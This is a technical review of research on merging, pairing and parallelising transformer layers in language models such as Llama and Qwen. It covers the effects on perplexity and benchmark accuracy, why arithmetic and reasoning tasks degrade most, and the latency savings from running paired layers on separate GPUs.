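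In 2025, Calvo González and colleagues merged contiguous stretches of layers in Llama 2 7B by averaging their weights, and measured perplexity for each stretch. The resulting colour map was "near identical" to the one for deleting the same stretches. They concluded that merging has no advantage over deletion, and suggested that the matrices average badly because they started from different initial values. Moderate differences can be hard to see between two colour maps, so the result is better evidence that merging doesn't help than that it does exactly as much harm as deletion.

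### Averaging two interchangeable layers

In GPT-2 Medium, averaging two adjacent layers did far more damage than overwriting one with the other. Garcia averaged the weights of layers 4 and 5, the most similar pair in the model, and replaced both layers with the result. The KL divergence from the intact model was 1.85, 51 times the 0.036 from overwriting.

Garcia then used perplexity on WikiText-2 to compare repeatedly averaging adjacent pairs of layers with deleting layers. The preprint calls the averaging "LaCo-style", but it is plain averaging, not the formula that Yang and colleagues use.

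| Layers removed from GPT-2 Medium | Rise in perplexity, deletion | Rise in perplexity, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 677% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 944% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 1,279% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 3,110% |

For one layer, that is a rise in loss of 2.05 nats per token against 0.05.

The linear calculation doesn't predict this. If the averaged layer wrote almost nothing, the damage should resemble that of deleting two layers, which caused a drop of about 12% when Garcia chose them well. The averaged layer must be writing something harmful. Attention is one possible source, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head with scrambled scores still copies a full mixture of tokens from the wrong places. Nobody has tested this explanation or found out why Llama 2's averaged layers appear to do less harm.

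Garcia's explanation is that the two layers are different solutions to nearly the same problem, and that the loss is high at the midpoint between their weights. The simplest cause would be that their hidden units are permuted relative to each other. But the earlier deletion tests suggest that layers 4 and 5 may also compute slightly different functions.

### Aligning the hidden units first

If averaging fails because the hidden units are in different orders, one remedy is to match the units first. Verma and Elbayad did this for pairs of separately trained BERT models. They ran the same text through both models, measured how strongly each hidden unit in one correlated with each unit in the other, and chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. For attention, they first matched the units within each possible pair of heads, then matched the heads themselves. Across ten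 pairs of models, merging this way gave consistently lower loss than plain averaging.

Merging two layers of one model is a different problem. Layers at the same depth in two BERT models trained on the same data have the same task, but neighbouring layers of one model may not. However, layers of one model already share the residual stream's coordinates, which Verma and Elbayad also had to align.

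Lamaakal aligned each layer's hidden units and heads with those of the layer before. The method then predicts each layer's weights from the previous layer's and stores only the prediction errors, which makes the file smaller. Aligned neighbours are therefore similar enough to help predict each other. But the method rebuilds every layer before the model runs, so it doesn't show whether one layer could replace two, and its results can't be compared with those of deleting layers.

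*Layer as Puzzle Pieces* (2025) avoids the matching problem with a method called CoMe, which ranks each layer's channels by how sensitive the model is to them and concatenates the top-ranked ones into one layer. Hidden units from different layers can be placed side by side without interfering because the order of units within a layer doesn't matter. Apart from normalization, an MLP with all the units of two MLPs would compute the sum of their updates, as summed parallel execution does. CoMe saves memory only by discarding some of the units.

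### Adding weight differences

LaCo, short for layer collapse, folds the m layers after layer l into layer l by adding their differences from it:

θ* = θ_l + (θ_{l+1} − θ_l) + … + (θ_{l+m} − θ_l).

The formula makes most sense if all the layers are small variations on one set of weights, because it then keeps the common part once and adds up the variations. With m = 1 it gives θ_{l+1}, so merging two layers is the same as deleting the earlier one. With m = 3 it gives θ_{l+1} + θ_{l+2} + θ_{l+3} − 2θ_l, which subtracts the first layer's weights twice instead of adding them.

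The evidence that the layers are small variations of one another is weak. Yang and colleagues report that corresponding matrices in adjacent layers are generally no more than 200 apart in Euclidean distance. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is a typical difference of about 0.05 per entry. Two unrelated matrices with entries of typical size 0.035 would be equally far apart, so the distance is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the weights. Yang and colleagues also merged every four consecutive layers between layers 10 and 19 and found that the output kept a cosine similarity above 0.996 with the original. But the direction of the residual stream changes little from one middle layer to the next, so deleting those layers might give a similarity nearly as high.

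The algorithm works from the top of the network down. At each position it tries a merge, runs a few sentences through the original and the merged model, and keeps the merge if the final hidden states are similar enough. Pruning Llama 2 7B this way took 15 seconds.

| Model | Layers | Parameters removed | Average benchmark score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 → 23 | 27.1% | 46.6 → 37.5 | 45.9 → 26.5 |
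| Llama 2 13B | 40 → 30 | 24.6% | 55.5 → 47.6 | 55.6 → 45.9 |

Yang and colleagues summarize such results by saying that the merged models keep over 80% of their performance, but on MMLU the merged 7B model kept only about 7% of its accuracy above chance, and the 13B model about 68%. The 7B model's perplexity rose from 4.46 to 13.93, an increase of 1.14 nats per token. Further training on about a billion tokens brought the model's average score back to 40.3.

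The LaCo paper mainly compares its method with LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, which make layers narrower. LaCo did better than both on average, but these comparisons don't show whether merging layers works better than deleting them.

### Merging against deletion

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *XMerge*, directly compared merging layers with deleting them on seven Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Their deletion baseline is ShortGPT, which removes the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. The merging methods are LaCo, CoMe, their own method XMerge, and two that merge similar layers, MKA (2024) and SWM. SWM comes from *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) and merges runs of consecutive layers whose outputs are similar enough. The table shows the number of models, out of seven, on which each method beat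 deletion on CORE, a combined score over 22 tasks.

| Method | 1 layer removed | 2 layers removed | 4 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCo | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| MKA | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| SWM | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| CoMe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XMerge | 3 | 5 | 7 |

With four layers removed from Llama-3-8B, deletion scored 0.528, close to the intact model's 0.561. The best of the four older merging methods scored 0.458. When only one layer is removed, LaCo's formula reduces to deletion, so its lower scores in that case probably come from choosing a worse layer.

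Deletion did badly on some of the smaller models, where perplexity sometimes rose sharply. With four layers removed, LaCo had lower perplexity than deletion on all seven models. Part of the reason is again the choice of layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the ShortGPT criterion selected the final layer, which is one of the most harmful layers to remove.

XMerge has the best results, but it doesn't combine weights. It keeps one layer of a pair and trains it for 300 steps on a small sample of text to match the pair's original output. Without that training, the method just deletes a layer, and the CORE score on Llama-3.2-3B drops from 0.406 to 0.344. XMerge's lead over the best competing method is also small on several models, and Hu and Ramachandran ran the compression with only one random seed.

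Further training narrows the gap even more. Hu and Ramachandran trained four of the compressed models in the same way to imitate the intact model. On Llama-3.2-1B with four layers removed, XMerge scored 0.201 and deletion 0.111 before this training, and 0.252 and 0.245 after it. SWM and CoMe ended up scoring lower than deletion on that model. On Qwen3-8B, SWM and XMerge both scored 0.358, and deletion scored 0.351.

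*GradPruner* (2026) also relies on later training. It adds weights from each pruned layer to the layer kept before it, but uses only a subset of them and takes their signs into account, because simple merging makes weights cancel. It still pairs units by position, adding unit 17 of one layer to unit 17 of another, so fine-tuning has to repair the mismatch. GradPruner merges layers because, in the paper's tests, deletion alone caused a significant drop in accuracy once it removed more than 30% of the layers.

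*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama, 2026) groups similar layers from anywhere in the network, keeps one layer from each group and then fine-tunes. Although the method has "fusion" in its name, it is layer deletion with a different way of choosing layers. It had the lowest perplexity on ten of thirteen models when compared with three methods that compress adjacent layers, including SWM, all with the same fine-tuning. Usama's premise is that there are 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. But a 32-layer model has 15 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones (465 against 31), so the larger count doesn't mean that distant layers are more alike than neighbours.

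### Why swapping works where averaging fails

Swapping layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium keeps each hidden unit's input and output weights together, and it affects the rest of the model only through what the two layers write to the residual stream. Averaging the layers' weights mixes the input weights of one unit with the output weights of another. Tolerance to reordering therefore depends on what the layers write to the stream, and layers with completely dissimilar weights can still be reordered.

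A failed merge doesn't show that two layers do different work, since MLPs A and B compute the same function but averaging their weights doesn't preserve it. Aligning the hidden units and heads of GPT-2's layers 4 and 5 before averaging them would help show why their merge fails. If the KL divergence fell from 1.85 to near 0.036, the order of the units was the main obstacle. If it stayed high, the two layers use different hidden units to produce updates that the rest of the model treats as nearly interchangeable.

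## Why arithmetic and multi-step reasoning suffer most

Rearranging the middle layers harms some abilities much more than others. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2's scores on GSM8K (maths word problems) and ARC (science exam questions) fell fastest under most of their changes, including reversing the layers, skipping them and running them in parallel. They think order matters less for "semantic" benchmarks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and suggest that a single pass through the model may include some step-by-step reasoning.

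There is good evidence that some tasks suffer more than others. The evidence that ordered reasoning is the cause is much weaker, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, answer length and scoring strictness.

### A wrong answer with the right method

Sun and colleagues show a GSM8K answer from the intact Llama 2 7B beside one from a version that runs some middle layers in parallel. The problem asks for the cost of three sets of clothes, each with shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42.

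| Step | Intact model | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 |
| Total | 243 | 192.50 |

The parallel version used the right prices and operations in the right order but got every result wrong. Its three products are close to the correct values (off by 2%, 4% and 13%), but they add up to 263, which is not the total it gave.

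The model therefore still handled the multi-step part of the problem but got individual calculations wrong. This makes sense because it writes each intermediate result into the text, where later passes can use it, so no single pass has to solve the whole problem.

The errors in this example could have come from averaging the layers' outputs rather than from changing their order. Sun and colleagues probably altered only three layers, since they note that starting one layer later would have altered a single layer. Averaging scaled each layer's update to a third of its usual size, which could be enough on its own to make a calculation fail.

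### Multiple-choice benchmarks

Calvo González and colleagues tested models with paired layers on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the most heavily altered versions, in which pairing cuts Llama 3.2 3B from 28 sequential steps to 20 and Llama 2 7B from 32 to 23. The last two columns give the share of the above-chance score that each model kept.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, kept | Llama 2 7B, kept |
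|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 79.9% → 74.2% | 81% | 94% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 75.6% → 64.1% | 77% | 91% |
| ARC Easy | 25% | 78.1% → 64.8% | 75% | 92% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 72.1% → 62.3% | 55% | 80% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25% | 45.2% → 36.2% | 55% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | 25% | 48.7% → 36.5% | 49% | 74% |
| MMLU | 25% | 56.1% → 31.1% | 20% | 49% |

Much of this spread follows task difficulty. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge both contain school science questions, but those in ARC Challenge are harder. Llama 3.2 3B kept 75% of its above-chance score on the easy set and 49% on the hard one. It kept at least 75% on the three benchmarks where it started furthest above chance. Reasoning tasks may therefore suffer more partly because models can barely do them to begin with. GSM8K is an extreme case, since Llama 2 7B solves only a small fraction of its problems even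 when intact.

MMLU doesn't fit that pattern. Llama 3.2 3B starts about as far above chance on MMLU as on Winogrande, but it kept only 20% on MMLU, compared with 55% on Winogrande. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and a large part of it tests knowledge, so the drop in its score is not clearly a failure of reasoning either.

The MMLU loss also starts abruptly. With pairing from layer 15 upwards, Llama 3.2 3B kept 96% of its above-chance MMLU score, slightly more than the 92% it kept on PIQA. Each additional pair below layer 15 lowered accuracy by about eight points. Llama 2 7B kept 98% with pairing from layer 14, 76% from layer 12 and 49% from layer 10. Which layers are paired seems to matter more for MMLU than how many.

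Zou and colleagues also tested the original LLaMA models, running layers in groups of two or four. The average score over ten benchmarks fell by only a few points, but the MMLU score fell further in most cases.

| Model | Layers in groups | Group size | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU kept | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13–30 | 2 | 35.1 → 32.9 | 78% | 65.0 → 63.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 15–30 | 4 | 35.1 → 33.2 | 81% | 65.0 → 61.5 |
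| LLaMA-13B | 11–38 | 2 | 46.7 → 40.7 | 72% | 67.8 → 65.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 15–38 | 4 | 46.7 → 43.1 | 83% | 67.8 → 65.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | 11–58 | 2 | 58.2 → 50.5 | 77% | 71.7 → 69.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 19–58 | 4 | 58.2 → 52.0 | 81% | 71.7 → 69.3 |

In LLaMA-33B, pairing lowered the MMLU score by 7.7 points, about three times the drop in the average. The score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, fell from 31.8 to 28.9. This drop is over 40% of the intact model's margin above chance, but that margin is so small that the drop could be noise. Zou and colleagues describe light fine-tuning as part of their method, so these models may not be frozen.

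The groups of four did less damage to MMLU than the pairs, although they removed more dependences between layers. In LLaMA-33B, the groups of four drop 60 cross-terms and the pairs drop 24. Zou and colleagues put the better results down to starting the groups later, at layer 19 instead of layer 11, which agrees with the abrupt losses in the pairing experiments. (Both versions pass some attention output between the layers of a group, which restores part of the missing information.)

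### Four explanations

At least four mechanisms could make maths and reasoning more fragile, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Why maths would suffer | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Later layers need results that earlier layers wrote, so losing or inverting cross-terms costs more | Even one-token sums fail, and questions that need more steps within one pass fail first |
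| Compounding | A long answer gives small errors many chances to occur | Damage grows with the length of the answer, and one-token answers barely suffer |
| Margin | An exact answer must beat every other token, but a multiple-choice answer only has to beat the other options | The same sums survive in multiple-choice form |
| Location | The layers that do arithmetic happen to lie in the altered stretch | Altering a different stretch spares arithmetic and harms something else |

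These explanations can all be true at once. Margin and compounding would reinforce each other, because a smaller margin on each token makes errors more likely, and those errors compound.

### Long answers and exact answers

Small error rates per token compound over long answers. If each token is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-token answer is fully correct only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it is fully correct about 90% of the time. If rearranging the layers made one more token in a hundred wrong, accuracy would therefore barely change on a benchmark with one-token answers but would fall sharply on one with long answers.

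*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors do not spread evenly over tokens. It proposes two error rates, a higher one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k of the n tokens are key. The clothes problem fits this version better. The parallel model made no mistake in its wording and was wrong in all four calculations. What compounds is then the number of calculations and not the number of words. If the reliability of one calculation fell from 95% to 70%, the chance of getting all four right would fall from 81% to 24%.

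Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled test in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only deletions among the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write out its answer, deletions in the middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially.

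Since the questions and the models were the same, the difference must come from the form of the answer. This supports compounding and margin together but can't separate their effects, because writing an answer out makes it longer and also removes the short list of options. Scoring may also contribute, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong.

The maths benchmarks in the same paper support the same conclusion. On MathQA, which is multiple-choice, deleting layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 to 0.08, though deleting middle layers also caused losses. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, deleting middle or deep layers lowered accuracy sharply. On HellaSwag, only the early layers mattered, and deleting them lowered accuracy by up to 0.3. This comparison is looser than the one on MMLU because the benchmarks use different questions.

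Compounding and margin cannot explain everything, though. The MMLU collapse under pairing happened on multiple-choice questions that required no written solution.

### Where in the network arithmetic happens

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested four versions of each, from the base model to versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Removing certain layers, mainly 15 and 18 in Llama and 23 in Qwen, sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 competition problems, with losses reaching 60 to 80%. The same layers were critical in nearly all versions of a model and at all five difficulty levels. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23.

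On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing any one layer reduced performance by at most 10 to 30%. TriviaQA answers are also free text that has to match a reference answer, but they are only a few words long. If needing an exact match were enough to make a task fragile, TriviaQA should have collapsed too, so the result counts against margin as the main explanation. Location and compounding remain possible explanations.

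Song and colleagues found critical layers for GSM8K in Qwen3-8B as well, including layers 6, 23 and 35, with accuracy losses above 0.5 in the worst cases. Layer 6 is also the boundary that Westerhoff and colleagues found in that model. In layer 35, removing a single attention head could cut accuracy by about 0.6.

The location explanation fits the design of the Painters study well. The study centres every stretch of layers it alters on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, so even narrow stretches would include layers such as 15 and 18, which matter in Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has shown that Llama 2's critical layers are in the same place, but the two models have the same number of layers and a similar design.

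Deleting a layer can show that its update is necessary, but not that the layer has to run at a particular point. A layer could be essential for arithmetic and still work when two of its neighbours swap places. Deletion results therefore apply most directly to averaged parallel execution, which comes close to deleting the layers, and much less to reversing or shuffling them.

Research on how models do arithmetic gives better evidence about order. *All for One* (2025) studied mental arithmetic, where the model must give the result as its next token without showing any working. It restricted what each part of the network could do and found that a very limited version kept high accuracy. In that version, a few specific middle layers move the operands to the last token, and the useful computation happens only at that token, in the late layers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly found that specific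 attention modules in Llama 3 8B and 70B bring the operands to the final token.

If the layers that compute run before the layers that move the operands, or at the same time, the operands aren't there yet. The damage would come from a few large cross-terms between particular layers, so here the dependence and location explanations describe the same mechanism. Shuffling only the layers after the transfer layers might do little harm.

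*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for the intermediate results of longer expressions in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that Calvo González and colleagues paired. It used the logit lens, a technique that passes the residual stream after each layer through the model's final output matrix. The intermediate result appeared as the top-ranked token in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, between layers 16 and 27 and always after an MLP rather than after attention. Switching off attention in layer 0 produced wrong answers in 95.7% of cases, but switching it off after layer 19 had a limited effect.

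The mildest pairing in that model covers layers 17 to 25, which are inside this window, and it barely changed the MMLU score. It might reduce accuracy much more on arithmetic with several operations, but Calvo González and colleagues did not include an arithmetic benchmark, so their table doesn't show whether it does.

The near-misses in the clothes problem may have a similar cause. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the logit lens and found numbers among the predictions from early in the network, but they were generally far from the correct result until the middle and late layers. In subtraction problems, the predictions reached roughly the right size some layers before they settled on the answer. If late layers turn an estimate into an exact figure, weakening or misplacing some layers could produce 50.50 instead of 49.50. This is speculative, because the evidence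 comes from a different model with its layers intact.

### Whether one pass chains several steps

If a model solved a problem in several steps within a single forward pass, the later steps would have to run in later layers, because a layer can use only the output of earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and didn't find it.

A test called residual erasure shows how deep into the network a model still uses each token. It replaces the residual stream at one token position, after one layer, with an average over many examples, leaves every other position unchanged, and measures how much the predicted answer changes. This is repeated for every position and layer. On a basic arithmetic question with several operations, Llama 3.1 8B used all the tokens about equally until the middle of the network and hardly used them afterwards. It did not use the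 operands of later operations any deeper in the network than those of earlier ones. Integrated gradients, a method that attributes the answer to each position at each layer, gave the same result. A two-hop factual question gave a less clear result, but again the second half of the network showed no sign of useful computation on the earlier tokens.

To go beyond single examples, they defined a depth score,

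d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l measures how strongly skipping layer l affects later layers' updates at later tokens. The score is the average layer number weighted by importance, so it rises when a model relies more on its late layers. Csordás and colleagues computed it for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

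The null result comes from 20 examples per level, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. The difficulty levels in MATH also describe whole problems, and a model that writes out its solution can handle a harder problem by using more tokens instead of more layers. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how the models solve these problems without using more depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) tested more variation and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the share of layers in effective use stayed about the same for larger models, harder tasks and models trained to reason at length.

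Other studies do find that models process hops in order of depth. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions with up to four hops, such as who is the instructor of the teacher of someone's advisor. Probes found all the intermediate people encoded at the last token before the answer. Interventions showed that the model relied on them in order, with shallower layers handling the earlier hops and deeper layers the later ones. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the intermediate entity of a two-hop question was clearly present by layer 5, and the final answer became more likely only after that layer.

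Results for general-purpose models are more mixed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that Llama 3 retains intermediate facts when it answers multi-hop questions, and under some filters later hops became readable in deeper layers. But on four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity was at the token naming the subject. That is hard to reconcile with a strict hop-by-hop procedure, although a probe can read facts the model doesn't use, and the model can use a fact before a probe can read it.

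Training probably explains much of the disagreement. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for deeper computations, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar data for 10,000 steps had only a marginal effect when they examined individual examples. A transformer can therefore learn to chain steps through its layers, but ordinary pre-training doesn't seem to teach this reliably.

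The rearrangement experiments all use general-purpose models, so this weakens the idea that GSM8K scores drop because a single pass runs through a chain of reasoning steps. There is much better evidence that scores drop because layers depend on each other within one calculation, where some fetch the operands and others use them.

### Missing controls

None of these studies tested arithmetic with one-token answers while the middle layers were shuffled or reversed. Such a test would prevent errors from compounding across generated tokens, so if accuracy still collapsed, the cause would have to lie within a single forward pass. Llama 3 models would suit this test because they encode numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, whereas Llama 2 splits 126 into separate digits. The test should also include parallel execution, with layer outputs both summed and averaged.

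One could test the margin explanation by posing the same sums as multiple-choice questions, with near-misses such as 116 and 142 as alternatives to 126. Random wrong options would make the test too easy, because a model that computes only the rough size of the answer could rule them out.

Another control, which needs no new benchmark, is to give the rearranged model a correct worked solution and measure its loss on each token, counting the digits of results separately from the words. Every token would then follow correct text, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate. If the loss rose only on the digits, that would show that the calculations themselves are fragile, whereas a small rise on every token would favour compounding errors as the explanation.

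Testing the location explanation requires intervening on a fixed-width stretch of layers at different positions in the network and scoring several tasks at each position. Calvo González and colleagues did this with perplexity, but perplexity averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens are the result of a calculation. The comparison across tasks should also use questions that the intact model answers with similar confidence. Otherwise arithmetic could look uniquely sensitive to order just because the intact model was barely getting it right.

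## Pairing consecutive layers to cut inference latency

Pairing consecutive layers reduces latency, the time a user waits for each token, but loses some accuracy. The size of the reduction depends on how the model ran before pairing. Published speed-ups use different baselines, so comparing them requires converting them to a common one.

### Why depth limits speed

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token needs a full pass through the layers. Layer 17 cannot start until layer 16 has finished, so the time per token is at least the number of layers times the minimum time to run one layer. Extra GPUs can make each layer run faster, but they don't reduce the number of layers that must run in sequence.

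Running two layers on the same input at the same time saves no time on a single GPU that is already fully used. Calvo González and colleagues note that one large matrix multiplication can use all of a GPU's cores, so two at once can take as long as two in a row. Memory bandwidth can impose the same limit. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 202 million parameters, which take up about 0.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second needs 0.2 milliseconds to load one layer and 0.4 milliseconds to load two, whether or not the loads overlap.

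A GPU that serves a small model to one user often has unused capacity. Bajpai, Verma and Hanawal (2026), in *Cannot Wait to Verify*, timed a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a Tesla T4, a small GPU from 2018. One layer took 5.8 milliseconds, and ten layers started together on the same input took 11.8. If every run takes a fixed amount of time plus some time per layer, the fixed part is about 5.1 of the 5.8 milliseconds. In that situation, running layers in parallel saves time even on one GPU.

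The usual way to run one request on several GPUs is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer between them. Each GPU computes an equal share of the heads in attention and of the hidden units in the MLP. The GPUs then add up their partial results so that each has the complete residual stream before the next sublayer starts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Track Transformers*, count two of these synchronizations per layer, or 64 for each pass through Llama 2 7B.

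If one GPU needs time w for the work in a layer, s GPUs need roughly

w/s + c,

where c is the fixed cost of launching the work and synchronizing. Once w/s is small compared with c, more GPUs do not help. Wu, Gao and Wu (2025), in *EasySpec*, measured this on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. The table gives tokens per second.

| Model | Layers not split | Split in 2 | Split in 4 | Split in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
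| Llama-3-8B | 36.8 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.4 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 37.2 | 36.5 | 37.1 | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Splitting made the large models about 1.5 times as fast, and using more than two parts added almost nothing. It did not speed up the small models, and it slowed Llama-3-8B down. Wu and colleagues used their own software, and a better-tuned system might gain more from four or eight GPUs. It would still face the limit, which can only be avoided by running fewer steps in sequence.

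### Groups of layers that share one input

The CQIL method of Zou and colleagues divides a stretch of middle layers into groups of p consecutive layers and gives each layer in a group its own GPU. All of them read the same stream x, and the group's output is

x + Σ [A_l(x) + F_l(x + A_l(x))],

where the sum runs over the layers l in the group, A_l is attention and F_l is the MLP. This is summed parallel execution in short groups, and with p = 2 it is pairing. The layers before the start layer s and after the end layer e run one at a time. With s = 9, e = 30 and p = 2, for example, LLaMA-7B runs layers 9 and 10 together, then 11 and 12, and so on up to 29 and 30, which reduces its 32 steps to 21.

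Zou and colleagues restore some of the lost information with a technique they call bypassing. When two neighbouring layers run in the normal order, the second layer's attention (A₂) and MLP (F₂) both read the outputs of the first layer's attention (A₁) and MLP (F₁). Pairing the layers removes all four links, but bypassing restores the one from A₁ to F₂. A₁ and A₂ finish at about the same time, before either MLP starts, so the first GPU can send the output of A₁ to the second in time for F₂ to read it. In a larger group, each MLP can receive the attention outputs of up to d earlier layers.

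Bypassing needs d(2p − d − 1)/2 transfers per group of p layers, so a group of four needs three transfers with d = 1 and six with d = 3. In LLaMA-7B with groups of four, raising d from 0 to 3 increased the average score over ten benchmarks from 60.9 to 61.5 and reduced the latency saving from 35.9% to 34.9%. The intact model scores 65.0, so bypassing recovers only a small part of the loss. Zou and colleagues use d = 1 in their main experiments.

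The next table compares each grouping's latency savings with the share of steps it removes, calculated from its start and end layers. The savings are averages over batches of 1 to 256 requests.

| Model | Group size | Steps in sequence | Steps removed | Latency saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2 | 32 → 23 | 28.1% | 27.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 4 | 32 → 20 | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 2 | 40 → 26 | 35.0% | 34.0% |
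| LLaMA-13B | 4 | 40 → 22 | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | 2 | 60 → 36 | 40.0% | 38.6% |
| LLaMA-33B | 4 | 60 → 30 | 50.0% | 48.3% |

The two columns on the right differ by less than two percentage points in every row. A group of four layers on four GPUs therefore takes only slightly longer than a single layer on one GPU, and communication between the GPUs adds little time.

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned their models before measuring the scores they report beside these savings. They trained for 8,000 steps on about half a billion tokens using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. An appendix gives the scores without fine-tuning.

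| Model | Intact | Groups of 2, frozen | Groups of 2, fine-tuned | Groups of 4, frozen | Groups of 4, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 65.0 | 60.2 | 63.2 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 67.8 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | 71.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

Fine-tuning recovers more than half of the loss in most cases, so the small drops in the main results overstate how well the frozen models tolerate grouping. One frozen score looks wrong, because LLaMA-7B gets 54.9% on HellaSwag with groups of two but 70.5% with groups of four. If the true figure is in the seventies, the average of 60.2 should be nearly two points higher.

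Zou and colleagues also compared their method with Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, a smaller, pruned model that had 55.1% lower latency than LLaMA-7B and scored 58.8. Running LLaMA-7B's layers in parallel groups of four cut latency by 36.0% and scored 61.5, but it needed four GPUs. Pairing layers in the pruned model cut latency by 66.0% relative to LLaMA-7B and scored 57.4.

### Pairs, triplets and larger groups

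Running a group of p layers in parallel removes p − 1 steps and drops p(p − 1)/2 cross-terms, a ratio of 2/p steps removed per cross-term dropped. The ratio is 1 for a pair, 2/3 for a triplet and 1/2 for a group of four. Pairs therefore drop the fewest cross-terms for a given number of steps removed, as long as there are enough tolerant layers to pair, but they cannot remove more than half of the steps.

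Calvo González and colleagues' results on frozen Llama 2 7B agree with this count. They tested pairing on every contiguous stretch of layers, as they had with shuffling. Pairing layers 4 to 29 raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 and left 19 steps. This did slightly less damage than running layers 17 to 27 all at once, which left 23 steps, even though the paired stretch includes some of the sensitive early layers. Triplets did worse than pairs.

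The rise to 9.1 still adds 0.38 nats per token, as much as shuffling layers 15 to 25 did. A developer would therefore pair a shorter stretch of layers, and where it starts matters more than where it ends. In LLaMA-7B, Zou and colleagues kept the end at layer 30 and moved the start from layer 13 to 9. This raised the latency saving from 27.0% to 32.4% and lowered the average score by 2.6 points. When they instead kept the start at 13 and moved the end from layer 24 to 30, the saving grew from 18.0% to 27.0% and the score fell by only 0.2 points.

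Calvo González and colleagues found that perplexity was lowest when the paired stretch ended at about layer 28 in Llama 2 7B and layer 25 in Llama 3.2 3B. They then extended the stretch to earlier layers. MMLU scores fell steeply once they paired more than 14 layers in Llama 2 7B or more than 10 in Llama 3.2 3B. Pairing 14 and 10 layers reduces the number of sequential steps from 32 to 25 and from 28 to 23, respectively.

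Larger groups can still remove more sequential steps than pairs if they start at a later layer. In LLaMA-33B, groups of four removed 30 steps and pairs removed 24, with average scores within 0.1 points of each other both before and after fine-tuning. This may be because the upper half of a 60-layer model has more layers that can run without one another's output than pairs can use. Nobody has tested triplets or groups of four as carefully in models released after 2023.

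### Putting a pair on two GPUs

Calvo González and colleagues call their method Layer Parallelism and build it on top of tensor parallelism, which still handles the unpaired layers. Their program departs from the pairing formula to run faster. A GPU can compute W₁x and W₂x together by stacking the two matrices and doing a single multiplication, but only if both products use the same x. In the exact formula the inputs differ, because each attention sublayer has its own normalization and each MLP takes its own layer's attention output as input.

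They therefore run a pair in two stages. Each GPU normalizes x with the weights of its own layer and runs that layer's attention. One synchronization then adds both results to the stream:

x′ = x + A_k(x) + A_{k+1}(x).

Both MLPs read this joint x′, and a second synchronization adds their outputs:

y = x′ + F_k(x′) + F_{k+1}(x′).

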